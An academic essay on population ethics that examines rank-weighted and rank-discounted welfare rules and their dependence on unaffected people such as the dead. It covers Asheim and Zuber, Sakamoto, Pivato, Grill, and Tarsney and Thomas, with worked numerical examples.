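Some defenders of rank weights accept that unaffected people can matter, because rank weights solve other problems. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, propose a rank-weighted rule for choices that affect how many people will ever live. They have climate policy in mind, since severe climate change could prevent a great many people from existing. Such a rule has to compare populations of different sizes, and the best-known ways of doing so all have consequences that are hard to accept.

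### The rank-discounted rule

The rule gives a population of n people the value

W = β(g(w₍₁₎) − g(c)) + β²(g(w₍₂₎) − g(c)) + … + βⁿ(g(w₍ₙ₎) − g(c))

As before, w₍₁₎ is the level of the worst-off person and w₍ₙ₎ that of the best-off. The discount factor β is between 0 and 1, and each step up the ranking multiplies the weight by β. The function g is continuous and increasing. It can be concave, as in a prioritarian rule, but it need not be, because the falling weights already favour the worse off. The critical level c is zero or higher, where zero is the level of a life that is neutral for the person living it. If nobody is above the critical level, adding someone at that level makes the population neither better nor worse.

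If β is 1/2 and the weights are rescaled so that the worst-off person's weight is 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. These weights fall very steeply, but they make the arithmetic easy. Unless stated otherwise, g is the identity function and the critical level is zero in the examples below.

Asheim and Zuber derive the rule from seven axioms, two of which are limited forms of existence independence. Under the first, adding someone who is no better off than anyone else in either option must not change the ranking of the two options. Under the second, adding someone who is no worse off than anyone else must not change it either, provided that the two options contain the same number of people. The first condition explains why the weights shrink by a constant factor. A new person at the bottom moves everyone else up one place, and this is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if everyone's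 weight shrinks in the same proportion.

Options A and B therefore tie under halving weights whether Cleo has 0 or 20, because Ann's weight is twice Bob's in both cases. If Cleo has 6, she ranks between Ann and Bob, so Ann's weight is four times Bob's and B wins by 10 to 9.5.

The discount factor β determines how strongly the rule favours the worst off. Asheim and Zuber prove that the rule approaches a form of leximin as β approaches 0 and, if g is concave, a prioritarian sum with a critical level as β approaches 1.

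### Two tyrannies

*Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (Asheim and Zuber 2018) addresses a problem that Marc Fleurbaey and the economist Bertil Tungodden described in 2010. A rule leads to the "tyranny of aggregation" if it lets tiny gains to enough well-off people justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off. It leads to the "tyranny of non-aggregation" if it lets a small gain to the worst off justify sacrifices by any number of other people.

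Suppose the worst-off person falls from 4 to 1 while everyone else rises from 100 to 101. Under the square-root rule, her loss is 2 − 1 = 1, and each of the others gains about 0.0499. Twenty of them gain slightly less than 1 in total and 21 gain about 1.05, so it takes 21 to outweigh her loss. Smaller gains can also outweigh it if enough people receive them. If the others rose only from 100 to 100.01, it would take 2,001 of them.

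Under halving weights, no number of people would be enough. The weights above the bottom place are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and their sum never reaches 1. If everyone else gains one unit, the total rises by less than 1, while the worst-off person's loss lowers it by 3. But her interests don't have absolute priority, because if she fell only from 4 to 3.6, a one-unit gain to a single other person would outweigh her loss, by 0.5 to 0.4.

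The table shows how many people must rise from 100 to 101 to outweigh each loss.

| Rule | Worst off falls from 4 to 1 | Worst off falls from 4 to 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 4 | 1 |
| Square-root prioritarian | 21 | 3 |
| Gini | 7 | 2 |
| Halving weights | No number is enough | 1 |
| Leximin | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The Gini rule does no better than the prioritarian one here. With seven people above her, the worst-off person has a weight of 15, so her loss counts for 45, but the other seven weights add up to 49. Rank weights prevent the tyranny of aggregation only if they fall fast enough to limit the total weight of a crowd, however large it is.

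### Replication invariance

Two modest principles rule out the tyrannies. Minimal aggregation requires that, for at least one population size, a small enough loss to one person be acceptable if everyone else gains enough. Minimal non-aggregation requires that some gain to a badly off person at the bottom outweigh some smaller loss to each of the best-off people, however many of them there are.

The two principles conflict with replication invariance, which requires the ranking of two options to stay the same if we copy every person in both options the same number of times. This condition seems harmless because copying leaves the proportion of people at each level unchanged. The Gini rule satisfies it because copying everyone changes neither the average nor the Gini index.

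Asheim and Zuber show that any rank-dependent rule satisfying replication invariance, along with continuity and a few other standard axioms, violates one of the two principles. It violates minimal aggregation if it puts all its weight on the lowest place, as maximin does, and minimal non-aggregation otherwise. Some of the rules that violate minimal non-aggregation, such as an equal mix of maximin and the average, keep a fixed share of the weight for the lowest place however large the population is. But suppose two people tie for the bottom and we can help only one of them. The other stays in the lowest place, so the gain counts only at the places above it, and the weight of each of those places shrinks towards nothing as the population grows. Small losses to enough well-off people can then outweigh the gain.

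Halving weights violate replication invariance. Suppose Ann and Bob can have either 4 and 10 or 5 and 7. The first option is better, by 9 to 8.5. If we give each of them a twin at the same level, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the two people at the bottom have a combined weight of 1.5 and the two at the top have 0.375. The first option then scores 9.75 and the second 10.125, so the second is better. The more copies we make, the closer the rule comes to leximin.

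Anyone who gives up replication invariance must also give up existence independence, and so let the existence of unaffected people affect which option is better. Suppose that one option is better than another for Ann and Bob alone. By existence independence, it is still better if their twins also exist, at the levels of the better option in both cases. The same reasoning applies to the twins, with Ann and Bob held at the levels of the worse option. Together, these steps show that the better option for one pair is also better for two pairs, as replication invariance requires.

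Asheim and Zuber also work out which weights avoid both tyrannies when each place, counting from the bottom, has a fixed relative weight. The second place must have some weight, and the weight at every place must be at least some fixed fraction of the sum of all the weights above it. Weights that halve at each place meet this condition because each weight equals the sum of all those above it. The weights 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on don't meet it, although their sum is finite. The hundredth weight is 0.0001, about a hundredth of the sum of the weights above it, and this fraction keeps shrinking towards zero at higher places.

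### When a large majority gains

The economist Norihito Sakamoto thinks minimal aggregation is too weak, because it requires gains to others to count at only one population size. In *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles*, Sakamoto (2023) considers two stronger principles. Under quantitative aggregation, large enough gains to each of some fixed number of people can always outweigh one person's small loss. Under ratio aggregation, the same is true of some fixed share of the population.

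Quantitative aggregation conflicts with minimal non-aggregation even without replication invariance. Suppose that a gain of 10 to a poor person always outweighs a loss of 1 to each of any number of rich people, and that gains of 5 to any three people always outweigh a loss of 1 to one person. In a population of six poor people and 198 rich ones, each poor person first gains 10 in turn, and every rich person loses 1 each time, so the rich lose 6 each. Then each poor person loses 11, one unit at a time, and each time three rich people who haven't yet gained anything gain 5 each. After 66 of these steps, all 198 rich people have gained 5. Every step is an improvement according to one of the two principles, but everyone ends up one unit worse off.

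Rank-discounted rules violate ratio aggregation, although ratio aggregation is compatible with minimal non-aggregation. In Sakamoto's example, each person's weight is that of the next person down divided by 1.01, and g is the square root. Suppose a million people all have 100, and then one falls to 90, 999 stay at 100, and the other 999,000 rise to 300. The rule ranks the new distribution as worse, because everyone who gains ranks above the thousand worst-off people, where each weight is less than 1/20,000 of the weight at the bottom.

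The verdict depends on the 999 people at 100, even though they are unaffected. Without them, the people who gain would be ranked from second place onward, and their gains would outweigh the loss by a factor of more than a thousand.

Sakamoto proposes a rule that avoids both tyrannies without using ranks. Its score is a weighted mix of the total shortfall below a poverty line, which lowers the score, and average well-being, which raises it. Suppose the line is at 10, the two parts have equal weight, and everyone but one person is above the line. If that person falls from 4 to 1, the score drops by at least 1.5, whatever the size of the population. If everyone else gains one unit, the average rises by less than 1, which adds less than 0.5 to the score. If they each gain four units, the gains outweigh the loss in any population of more than seven.

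For a fixed number of people, this score is a sum with one term for each person, so the rule is separable. The number of unaffected people still matters, because they dilute the average, but their level of well-being does not. Avoiding the tyrannies is therefore a reason to reject existence independence, but not separability.

Sakamoto finds that the rule can favour making one person miserable to raise everyone else in a large population from 100 to 200, if poverty gets less weight and the poverty line is set at zero.

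### Three conclusions about population size

Parfit's repugnant conclusion is that, for any population whose members all have excellent lives, some larger population whose members have lives barely worth living would be better. Total utilitarianism implies it, because a thousand people at welfare level 100 have a total of 100,000, and 1,000,001 people at 0.1 have slightly more. Prioritarian sums with a critical level of zero imply it too.

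A higher critical level avoids this conclusion but leads to another. Suppose we subtract a critical level of 5 from each person's welfare and add up the results. A life at 1, though worth living, lowers the total by 4. A thousand people with terrible lives at −100 score −105,000, and 26,251 people at 1 score −105,004, which is worse. This illustrates the very sadistic conclusion, that for any population with terrible lives, there is a worse population made up entirely of lives worth living.

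Average utilitarianism avoids both conclusions, but it ranks one person at welfare level 101 above a billion people at 100. This is an instance of the reversed repugnant conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, it would be better if there were instead a single person with a slightly better life. Maximin also implies this conclusion.

Halving weights avoid all three, because any number of people at the same level are worth at most twice as much as one of them alone. No number of people at 0.1 is worth more than 0.2, while a thousand people at 100 are worth almost 200. With a critical level of 5, no number of people at 1 scores below −8, while a single person at −100 scores −105. Without a critical level, two people at 100 score 150, which is more than one person at 101 scores.

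Asheim and Zuber prove that this limit is essential. A rule that adds up weighted terms in this way, with a fixed weight for each place, avoids all three conclusions exactly when the second place has some weight and the sum of the weights is finite. They see this as a strong point in favour of rank-discounting, and it is the main advantage a defender can weigh against the Egyptology objection.

The limit also makes large numbers of people count for very little. Under halving weights, seven people at 100 are better than any number of people at 99, because the seven score 198.4 and the others cannot exceed 198. This is close to the reversed repugnant conclusion, though that conclusion, as defined, compares a large population with just one person. Sakamoto makes the same criticism using a discount of 1%, under which a thousand people at 100 are better than a million at 99.

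### Repugnance with a background population

Definitions of the repugnant conclusion usually compare two populations on the assumption that nobody else exists. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson (2021) object that every real choice has a background population, which includes at least the dead. They see no reason why a conclusion should be less repugnant when other people exist.

Adding a background population makes average utilitarianism look much worse. In one of their examples, ten people at −10 exist whatever we do, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at 0.000001. The first option raises the average to −0.5 and the second raises it to about −0.01, so an average utilitarian must prefer adding the 10,000 lives that are barely worth living. A total utilitarian prefers adding the ten good ones.

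The rank-discounted rule does better. Asheim and Zuber prove that, under it, adding some number of good lives is better than adding any larger number of much worse ones, whatever the background population. With halving weights, for example, adding one person at 100 is always better than adding any number of people at 1.

But Spears and Budolfson show that the rule still implies what they call the extended very repugnant conclusion, which allows tiny benefits to go to existing people as well as to new ones. Suppose twenty people exist at −200. Under halving weights, it is better to raise each of them by 0.01 and create a billion people at −100 than to leave them as they are and create a billion people at 100. Raising the twenty adds about 0.02 to the score. Creating the billion at 100 instead of −100 adds less than 0.0004, because the newcomers all rank above the twenty and so get very little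 weight.

Spears and Budolfson conclude that avoiding repugnance can't help us choose between rules, because every plausible rule implies some version of the repugnant conclusion. A defender of rank-discounting could reply that the extended version involves a different trade-off, since it helps people who are already suffering terribly. This reply is only partly convincing, because the billion newcomers at −100 would suffer terribly too.

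### A wider family with the same problem

Other rank-based rules for populations of different sizes don't avoid this kind of result. Pivato (2019), in *Rank-additive population ethics*, studies a wider family of rules. Each rank, counted from the bottom, has its own increasing function, which is applied to the wellbeing of the person at that rank. The value of a population is the sum of these functions' values. Pivato assumes anonymity, continuity and the Pareto principle, but his main axiom is trade-off consistency. For example, if raising the third-worst-off person from 4 to 5 matters as much as raising the sixth from 8 to 10 in one population, the two changes must matter equally in every population where they are possible. He also assumes that, for every population size, some population of that size is as good as an empty world. These axioms give the wider family, and adding independence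 from the existence of people at the bottom narrows it to the rank-discounted rules.

Rules in this family can avoid the repugnant conclusion while favouring transfers to the worse off. Pivato also examines rules that treat people who never exist as having a level of zero. Under these rules, adding a life worth living is always an improvement, but none can both avoid the repugnant conclusion and favour such transfers at every level.

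Pivato thinks rank-weighted rules that avoid the repugnant conclusion suffer from "excess egalitarianism". He imagines a prosperous world in which we can either raise fifty people's well-being from 99 to 100 or save humanity from an asteroid, which would allow a future civilisation of a trillion people with a well-being of a million each. If enough people already exist, such a rule favours raising the fifty. Fifty existing people are enough under halving weights, because raising them adds almost 2 to the score, while the trillion people above them would add less than two billionths.

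In another of his examples, nearly everyone has an excellent life at 10,000, but about one person in a million has a life at −1. Such a society gets worse as it grows, because the people at −1 fill more of the lowest ranks. Under halving weights, its value is negative once it has 14 million people, which makes it worse than having nobody. Under gentler weights, its value would still eventually become negative, but at a larger population.

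### What unaffected people change

Suppose that Ann is the worst-off person and Bob the best-off. If nobody else exists, Bob's weight under halving weights is 1/2 of Ann's. If ten unaffected people stand between them, his weight is 1/2048 of hers. Bob could then lose 2,000 small units for each one that Ann gained, and the change would still be an improvement. (Under the Gini rule, it would be 1/23.)

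The ten people also bring back something very like the tyranny of non-aggregation. All the weights above them add up to 1/1024, so a gain of 0.1 to Ann outweighs a loss of 100 to everyone above the ten, however many there are, as long as they stay above the ten. With enough people in between, a slight gain to one person at the bottom can justify large losses to many people who are better off. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge this as a drawback of every rule that avoids the three population conclusions in the way they do. Minimal aggregation doesn't rule it out, because it applies only when everyone except one person gains.

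The Egyptology objection also applies in its original form, which concerns having children. In the example with eight living people at 6 and twelve Egyptians, suppose that the child would have 7. If the Egyptians had 3, she would be the best-off person in history, and adding her would raise the score slightly. If they had 8, she would rank below them and halve the weight of all twelve, so she would need a level of almost 8 for her birth to be an improvement. The axiom about people at the top doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to options with the same number of people.

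Asheim and Zuber say plainly that their approach is inconsistent with existence independence. They write that when we evaluate a policy of limited scope, it is "essential to take into account the existence and utility of non-affected people". These include people in the far future, whose numbers and well-being depend on later generations' population policies, so we must consider those policies today. Asheim and Zuber would prefer to count only present and future people, but they accept that the rule must also count the dead to be consistent over time, since otherwise a death could reverse a plan.

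They add that the loss of existence independence might have important implications for population ethics. Their case for accepting the dependence on the dead is that the alternatives are worse, not that it is acceptable in itself. The strength of that case depends on how bad the repugnant conclusion is compared with letting the ancient Egyptians affect whether a couple should have a child.

Pivato considers several ways of leaving some people out of the ranking and finds a problem with each. He settles on treating the well-being of people we know nothing about like any other uncertainty, assigning probabilities and maximising expected value. Suppose Ann is certainly the worst-off person, and either nobody or ten people stand between her and Bob, with equal probability. Bob's expected weight under halving weights is then about a quarter of Ann's. A decision-maker can calculate this weight,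 but evidence about the ten people would still change how much Bob's interests count.

To reduce this dependence, Pivato suggests making the functions for different ranks as similar as possible, so that it matters little whether someone ranks 100th or 10,000th, and using concave functions to favour the worse off. These choices would bring the rule closer to a prioritarian sum. Asheim and Zuber's rule can't be brought much closer to such a sum, because it avoids the repugnant conclusion only by letting the weights shrink towards zero.

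## Counting only some people when ranks are set

Asheim and Zuber accept that the dead must stay in the ranking. Anyone who finds it absurd to count the ancient Egyptians could instead use a rank-weighted rule that ranks only present and future people, only people of the same generation, or only people who are connected to one another.

### Present and future people

A government that ranks only living people will switch from option A to option B when Cleo, who is at level 20, dies, because the Gini rule then favours B by 23 to 22. Following the rule at each date can leave Ann and Bob worse off than necessary. Suppose the government starts with A, and switching to B later would take 0.1 units from each of them. After Cleo's death, the rule still favours switching, because 3 × 4.9 + 7.9 = 22.6, which is more than 22. Ann and Bob end up with 4.9 and 7.9 instead of the 5 and 8 they would have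 had if the government had chosen B at the start. A government that foresaw this could choose B at once or bind itself to A, but either choice would go against the rule's ranking of A and B at one of the two dates.

Under the Gini rule, the death of someone worse off than both Ann and Bob does not change their weights. Under a rank-discounted rule, only the deaths of people ranked between Ann and Bob affect how the two compare, so reversals are rarer but still possible.

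We also have to decide who counts as present. *Average Utilitarianisms* (Hurka 1982) shows that the familiar argument about killing below-average people applies if we average happiness over the people alive at each moment and then add up the averages. Some averages that include only future people and times have similar results. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2001) evaluates complete histories for this reason.

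The Gini rule has the same problem if we apply it to whoever is alive next year. With Ann, Bob and Cleo at 4, 10 and 20, average well-being times one minus the Gini index is 7.8. If Ann dies today, the figure for the other two is 12.5. A defender can avoid this result by listing everyone alive at the time of the decision and keeping them on the list even if they later die. If dying today would cut Ann's lifetime well-being from 4 to 3, the figure falls to 7.2, so her death makes things worse. But next year's decisions will use a new list without anyone who has died, so someone following the rule may still reverse an earlier plan.

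A rule could count only future years, leaving out even the past years of people who are still alive. This causes reversals even when nobody dies. *Time-consistent fair social choice* (Miyagishima 2023) gives an example in which Al consumed 20 units in the first period and will have nothing from now on, while Bill had nothing then and will have 10 in every later period. Suppose each period matters half as much as the one before, so that a constant income in all later periods is worth as much as one payment of that size in the first. Over their whole lives, Al has 20 and Bill has 10. Moving two units a period from Bill to Al narrows the gap between their future incomes, from 10 for Bill and 0 for Al to 8 and 2, but widens the gap between their whole lives, from 10 and 20 to 8 and 22. An egalitarian who considers only the future will therefore favour a transfer that she would have ruled out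 at the start.

Miyagishima responds with a version of maximin that compares whole lives. Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, keeps the same form of judgement at every date but lets the past set the weights. In his example, taken from Aesop's fable, Ant and Grasshopper each start the summer with two units of food. Ant eats one and stores one, Grasshopper eats both, and in winter only Ant's stored unit is left. Splitting it equally would give Ant 1.5 units and Grasshopper 2.5 over the two seasons. One of the rules Hayashi studies adds up −e^(−w), where w is a person's total well-being over both seasons. Since e^(−(past + future)) = e^(−past) × e^(−future), each person's past acts as a weight on her future. If well-being equals food eaten, this rule gives the whole unit to Ant, and both end up with 2.

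These solutions apply to the pasts of living people. A rank-weighted rule might treat the dead in a similar way, by storing the weights that living people have when someone dies. When Cleo dies, the government could delete her from its records but keep Ann's weight at 5 and Bob's at 3. That works until some policy would raise Bob above Cleo's level of 20, when his weight should fall to 1. To get every such case right, the government must remember how many dead people were above each level of well-being, which is most of the information it was trying to discard.

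Several theorems confirm that the difficulty is general. Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) shows that a social ranking that respects the Pareto principle can ignore history and stay consistent over time only if it is a weighted sum of individual utilities. In *Intertemporally Consistent Population Ethics* (2002), Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson let the number of people vary. They find that judgements based only on present and future well-being can agree with a timeless ranking only under additive rules that imply the repugnant conclusion, and infer that history must matter to some extent.

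Ignoring only the dead, while still counting the pasts of the living, does not avoid the problem. *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995) shows that this requirement also leads to adding up well-being, with a critical level when the number of people can vary. A defender of rank weights who leaves out the dead must therefore accept plans that reverse.

She also still has to count remote strangers who are alive. Blackorby and colleagues imagine a group of people who leave Earth, drift through space for several generations and settle on a distant planet. Once they lose contact with Earth, nothing either group does affects the other. If Ann and Bob are colonists and Cleo lives on Earth, Cleo's well-being can still determine whether Ann or Bob should get help.

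### One generation at a time

The philosopher Kalle Grill proposes comparing people only with others born at about the same time. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, gives a population the value

V = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

where a₁ is the average lifetime well-being of everyone born in year 1, a₂ the average for year 2, and so on. The Egyptians affect only the averages for the years in which they were born. Those terms are the same whether or not a couple has a child today, so they cancel.

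Grill averages because the number of future people doesn't seem important to him, provided that there are enough for rich and varied lives and that humanity continues. Under the formula, humanity's continuing has value because each new generation with positive average well-being adds to the sum. Economists often use similar formulas. Tarsney and colleagues point out that climate policy models commonly add up each period's average well-being, partly for convenience.

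Grill's version assigns each life to its year of birth, which nothing later in life can change. This avoids a problem that arises if each life counts in every year it lasts. Suppose that two people are born in the same year and both live to 80, with lifetime well-being of 90 and 50. The sum of the yearly averages would be 80 × 70 = 5,600. If the second person instead died at 70, with a lifetime well-being of 48, the sum would be 70 × 69 + 10 × 90 = 5,730, so her early death would count as an improvement. Assigning lives to the year of death can have the same result.

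It also prevents the reversal caused by Cleo's death, at least if she was born in the same year as Ann and Bob, because she stays in their birth-year group after she dies. Anyone applying the rule needs records of the dead, but only of those who share a birth year with someone the choice affects.

Grill concedes that his view does not answer a more general objection. He finds it implausible that his own life should have less value the happier his brother is. He finds this objection quite convincing for people who already exist, and notes that it also applies to Asheim and Zuber's rule, but it troubles him less for future people. If we set up a trust fund for someone who will be born in 2207, and then learn that twice as many people will be born that year as we thought, he is content to say that the benefit is worth half as much.

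This concession limits how a defender of rank weights can use Grill's view. Ann and Bob are alive, and Grill thinks the value of improving an existing person's life should not depend on how others are doing.

Tarsney and colleagues reply that being born at the same time doesn't make people relevant to each other. The Mesoamerican woman in their example has no more reason than we do to consider the Egyptians across the ocean. If animals count, a couple might have reason to avoid conceiving in a year when periodical cicadas hatch. In another year, their well-off child would belong to a smaller group and so raise its average by more.

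Their next objection comes from special relativity. Observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two events happened first if the events are so far apart that no signal could pass between them. They can also disagree about how much time passes between events that a signal could connect. Whether a child on a distant planet was born in the same year as a child on Earth therefore depends on who is measuring. A rule that groups people by birth year must either let the value of a population vary with the observer's speed or treat one observer's clock as morally special. Neither option is attractive, though views that discount the future just because it is later face the same choice.

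The objection they call decisive arises even without distant planets. Kim and Jon are born in the first of two periods, with well-being of 31 and 21, and Iris is born in the second, with 11. The averages for the two periods are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If Jon is born in the second period instead and everyone is one unit worse off, the averages are 30 and 15, which add up to 45. By this rule the change is an improvement, although it is worse for all three people. Jon was below the average in the group he left and above it in the group he joined, so his move raised both averages.

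Even if nobody can be born in a different generation and still be the same person, Tarsney and colleagues think the verdict would be hardly less counterintuitive if someone else replaced Jon. The problem also arises with short delays. Grill suggests giving each year the average for a 31-year window centred on it, so that years without births don't count for nothing. This makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. Suppose that Kim and Jon are born in the same year and Iris 31 years later. If Jon is born one year later than planned, he leaves one window, where only Kim remains, and enters another, where Iris had been alone. The sum over all the windows rises from 1,147 to 1,157. If the delay also leaves each person 0.1 units worse off, the sum still rises, to 1,150.8.

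Grill's article, published before this criticism, defends the importance of timing. He thinks it is better for every generation to include many good lives than for some generations to do well and others badly, even if the same lives are lived in both cases. That could explain why Jon's later birth is an improvement in one respect, but not how spreading good lives more evenly could outweigh a loss to everyone.

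Would it help to rank people within each generation instead of averaging? The grouping is the same, so the objections about remote contemporaries and relativity carry over unchanged. The point about contemporaries also affects more choices. When nobody's existence or date of birth is at stake, the levels of unaffected people cannot change Grill's ranking, but under rank weights an unreachable contemporary's level can still decide between options A and B. The three-person case carries over as well:

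| Rule within each period | Jon born in period 1 | Jon born in period 2, everyone worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 26 + 11 = 37 | 30 + 15 = **45** |
| Average × (1 − Gini index) | 23.5 + 11 = 34.5 | 30 + 12.5 = **42.5** |
| Halving weights | 36.5 + 11 = 47.5 | 30 + 20 = **50** |

If a policy doesn't affect when anyone is born, this cannot happen, because a generation's score always falls when all its members lose. But ranking within generations has another problem that doesn't involve the timing of births. Suppose a poor generation contains two people, at 2 and 3, and a rich one contains two, at 50 and 100. Within each generation the Gini weights are 3 and 1. Under this rule, moving one unit from the person at 50 to the person at 3 makes things worse, because a unit counts three times as much for the worse-off member of the rich generation as for the better-off member of the poor one.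 The rule therefore violates the transfer principle between generations, and that principle was one of the main reasons for using rank weights. An average of a concave function of well-being within each generation would get this case right, but it wouldn't use ranks.

Adding up generations also removes the main advantage of rank-discounting, that it avoids the repugnant conclusion. If every generation gets its own set of weights, their total grows without limit as generations are added. Hurka had noticed this consequence of adding up averages over time, and Grill gives a numerical example. If an extremely good life is at 1,000 and a life at 1 is barely worth living, five million years of extremely good lives are worth no more than five billion years of lives at 1. He suggests accepting this or giving extra weight to high averages. A defender of rank weights could do the same, but she could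 no longer argue that avoiding such conclusions makes up for the drawbacks of rank weights.

### People who have something to do with one another

The remaining approach is to count only trading partners and fellow citizens when setting ranks. Tarsney and colleagues find this less implausible than counting the Egyptians, and they call a view of this kind relational egalitarianism. A child will deal with her neighbours and share a government with them, so a large gap between her and them could plausibly be unfair. It is much harder to see how a gap between her and an ancient Egyptian could be unfair.

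This approach gives the intuitive answer about the space colonists, who can ignore people on Earth once the two groups have no connection. Blackorby and colleagues use that case to argue for existence independence, but it supports only the narrower claim that we can ignore people who have no connection to those affected.

Relations of this kind cannot sort people into separate groups, as Tarsney and colleagues point out. Ann may trade with Bob, and Bob with Cleo, while Ann and Cleo have no dealings. If we put all three in one group, we compare Ann with Cleo, but if we divide them, we separate two people who trade. Putting everyone connected by a chain into the same group would include the Egyptians again, because Ann knew her grandmother, who knew hers, and 80 links of 50 years each reach back 4,000 years. A formula like Grill's, which gives each group a score and adds up the scores, therefore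 cannot use these relations.

A rank-weighted rule can do without groups, however. The Gini rule gives someone with m people better off than her a weight of 2m + 1, and we could let m include only the people to whom she is related. If Ann and Bob are related and Cleo has 20, the scores depend on Cleo's relations as follows:

| Cleo is related to | Ann's weight | Bob's weight | Option A | Option B |
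|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 1 | 42 | **43** |
| Ann only | 5 | 1 | 50 | **53** |
| Bob only | 3 | 3 | **62** | 59 |
| Both | 5 | 3 | **70** | 69 |

If Cleo is related to neither of them, she adds 20 to both scores, so her level doesn't affect the comparison. Chains of relations don't change this. An Egyptian related to Cleo could change Cleo's weight, but her contribution would still be the same under both options and would cancel.

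A drawback is that people with few relations get little weight. A hermit at well-being level 1 who deals with nobody has a weight of 1. Bob, at level 10, has a weight of 3 if he deals with just one person who is better off. Moving a unit of well-being from Bob to the hermit therefore makes things worse. This violates the transfer principle again, and more disturbingly, because some of the people who most need help are isolated. Applying a sufficiently concave function to everyone's well-being before weighting it would fix this example. The hermit's claim would then depend on how badly off he is in absolute terms, as prioritarians think it should.

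The score can also rise when a choice creates or ends a relation and leaves everyone involved worse off. Suppose Ann and Bob, at 4 and 10, have no dealings with each other. Their weights are both 1, and the score is 14. A policy that makes them trading partners but leaves them at 3.9 and 9.9 raises Ann's weight to 3 and the score to 21.6. A rule that subtracts half the gap between each related pair from total well-being can instead favor ending a relation. If Ann and Bob trade, at 4 and 10, the score is 14 − 3 = 11. If they stop trading and fall to 3.9 and 9.9, it is 13.8. As with Jon's birth, the score rises because the choice changes who is compared with whom.

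The approach also doesn't automatically prevent plans from reversing. Suppose Cleo, at 20, deals with both Ann and Bob and then leaves with the colonists. If only current relations count, the rule switches from A to B when she loses contact, just as it did when she died. Counting everyone Ann or Bob has ever had a significant relation with would keep the ranking stable, but some dead people would then matter to the choice, such as Ann's grandmother or Bob's former business partner. A relational egalitarian may accept this, since it is far more plausible than the choice depending on the ancient Egyptians.

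## Choices made against a large unaffected population

A rank-weighted rule that counts everyone who ever lives has to rank a background population far larger than the group any ordinary decision affects. In the version of their paper published in *Ergo* in 2024, Tarsney and Thomas prove that many non-separable rules behave almost like separable ones when the background is large enough. A large background may therefore be less of a problem for such a rule than the Egyptology objection, which is about exactly those people, would suggest. People who disagree about separability might then agree about what to do.

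### What convergence means

Suppose two options would add different groups of people, X and Y, to a background population Z. Rule A converges with rule B if, whenever B ranks X with Z above Y with Z, A does too once Z is large enough. Some feature of Z, such as its average welfare or the share of people at each welfare level, must stay fixed as Z grows. How large Z must be depends on X and Y. If B ranks the two options equally, A may rank them either way.

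Average utilitarianism is the simplest case. Suppose that 10 billion people exist at a welfare level of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create another 10 billion people at 1.5. If nobody else ever lives, the averages are 2 and 1.25, and creating more people at 1.5 could never raise the second average to 2. But if there is also a background population with an average of 0, creating the new people gives the higher average once that population exceeds 30 billion. With a background population of 109 billion, the average is 0.168 if we raise the existing people to 2 and 0.194 if we create the new people.

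As the background population grows, average utilitarianism approaches a rule that adds up how far each person's welfare is above or below a critical level, which is the background's average. In the example that average is 0, so the options score 20 billion and 25 billion. If it were 1.4, they would score 6 billion and −3 billion, and helping the existing people would be better.

A high background average has worse implications. If a huge background population has an average welfare of 5, average utilitarianism ranks adding ten people at −10 above adding a hundred people at 3, because the ten fall short of that average by a total of 150 and the hundred by a total of 200.

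### How the background sets the priority weights

The result closest to the Gini rule concerns a rule that subtracts a penalty for inequality from total well-being:

W = total well-being − a × n × (average gap between two people)

Here n is the number of people, and the average covers all ordered pairs, as in the Gini index. The number a is the weight given to inequality. Tarsney and Thomas keep it below 1/2 so that a gain to the best-off person always increases W. When a is 1/2, W equals total well-being multiplied by (1 − the Gini index), so W ranks distributions among a fixed number of people as the Gini rule does.

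Suppose someone gains a small amount ε, and a share F of the population is worse off than she is. Her gap to each of those people widens by ε, and her gap to everyone else narrows by ε, so her average gap changes by (2F − 1)ε. Each gap appears twice among the ordered pairs, so the penalty changes by 2a(2F − 1)ε. The gain therefore has a weight of

1 − 2a(2F − 1)

| Importance of inequality, a | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
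|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 1.64 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 (Gini) | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

A choice in a small population can change people's percentiles and therefore their weights, but in a large population, what happens to Ann and Bob barely changes the share of people below any given level. Each level of well-being then has its own weight, which never rises as the level goes up, so the limiting rule is prioritarian. Its function is a person's level minus 2a times her average distance from the members of the background, plus a constant that matters only when the number of people varies.

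Take a = 1/4 and a large background population in which everyone has 6. Apart from a constant, each person's term is her level minus half its distance from 6. Option A, with Ann at 4 and Bob at 10, scores 3 + 8 = 11. Option B, with Ann at 5 and Bob at 8, scores 4.5 + 7 = 11.5, so B is better. If the background is at 20 instead, A scores 1 and B scores −0.5, so A is better. The background need not be very large here. A is better if Ann and Bob are alone, but adding two people at 6 is enough to make B better.

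When the background population is large, the rule treats Cleo much as a prioritarian does. Moving one Egyptian past Ann changes her percentile by about one part in 117 billion, which could matter only in a near tie. An official could work out the weights once and then add up terms, without checking how each unaffected person fared. But the well-being of the Egyptians as a group, along with that of everyone else in the background, still determines how much priority the worse off get. A prioritarian chooses a concave function based on how much she thinks it matters to help people at each level, whereas this rule derives its function from the distribution of well-being in history. The Egyptology objection therefore survives in this form, because a different history would have given Ann a different claim against Bob.

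The earlier example with 109 billion dead people shows how much difference this can make. Ann is at the 10th percentile of the living and Bob is at the 50th.

| Who is in the ranking | Ann's weight ÷ Bob's, a = 1/4 | Ann's weight ÷ Bob's, Gini rule |
|---|---|---|
| The living only | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| The dead too, all below Ann | 1.05 | 1.80 |
| The dead too, all above Bob | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| The dead too, all between them | 2.80 | 29.05 |

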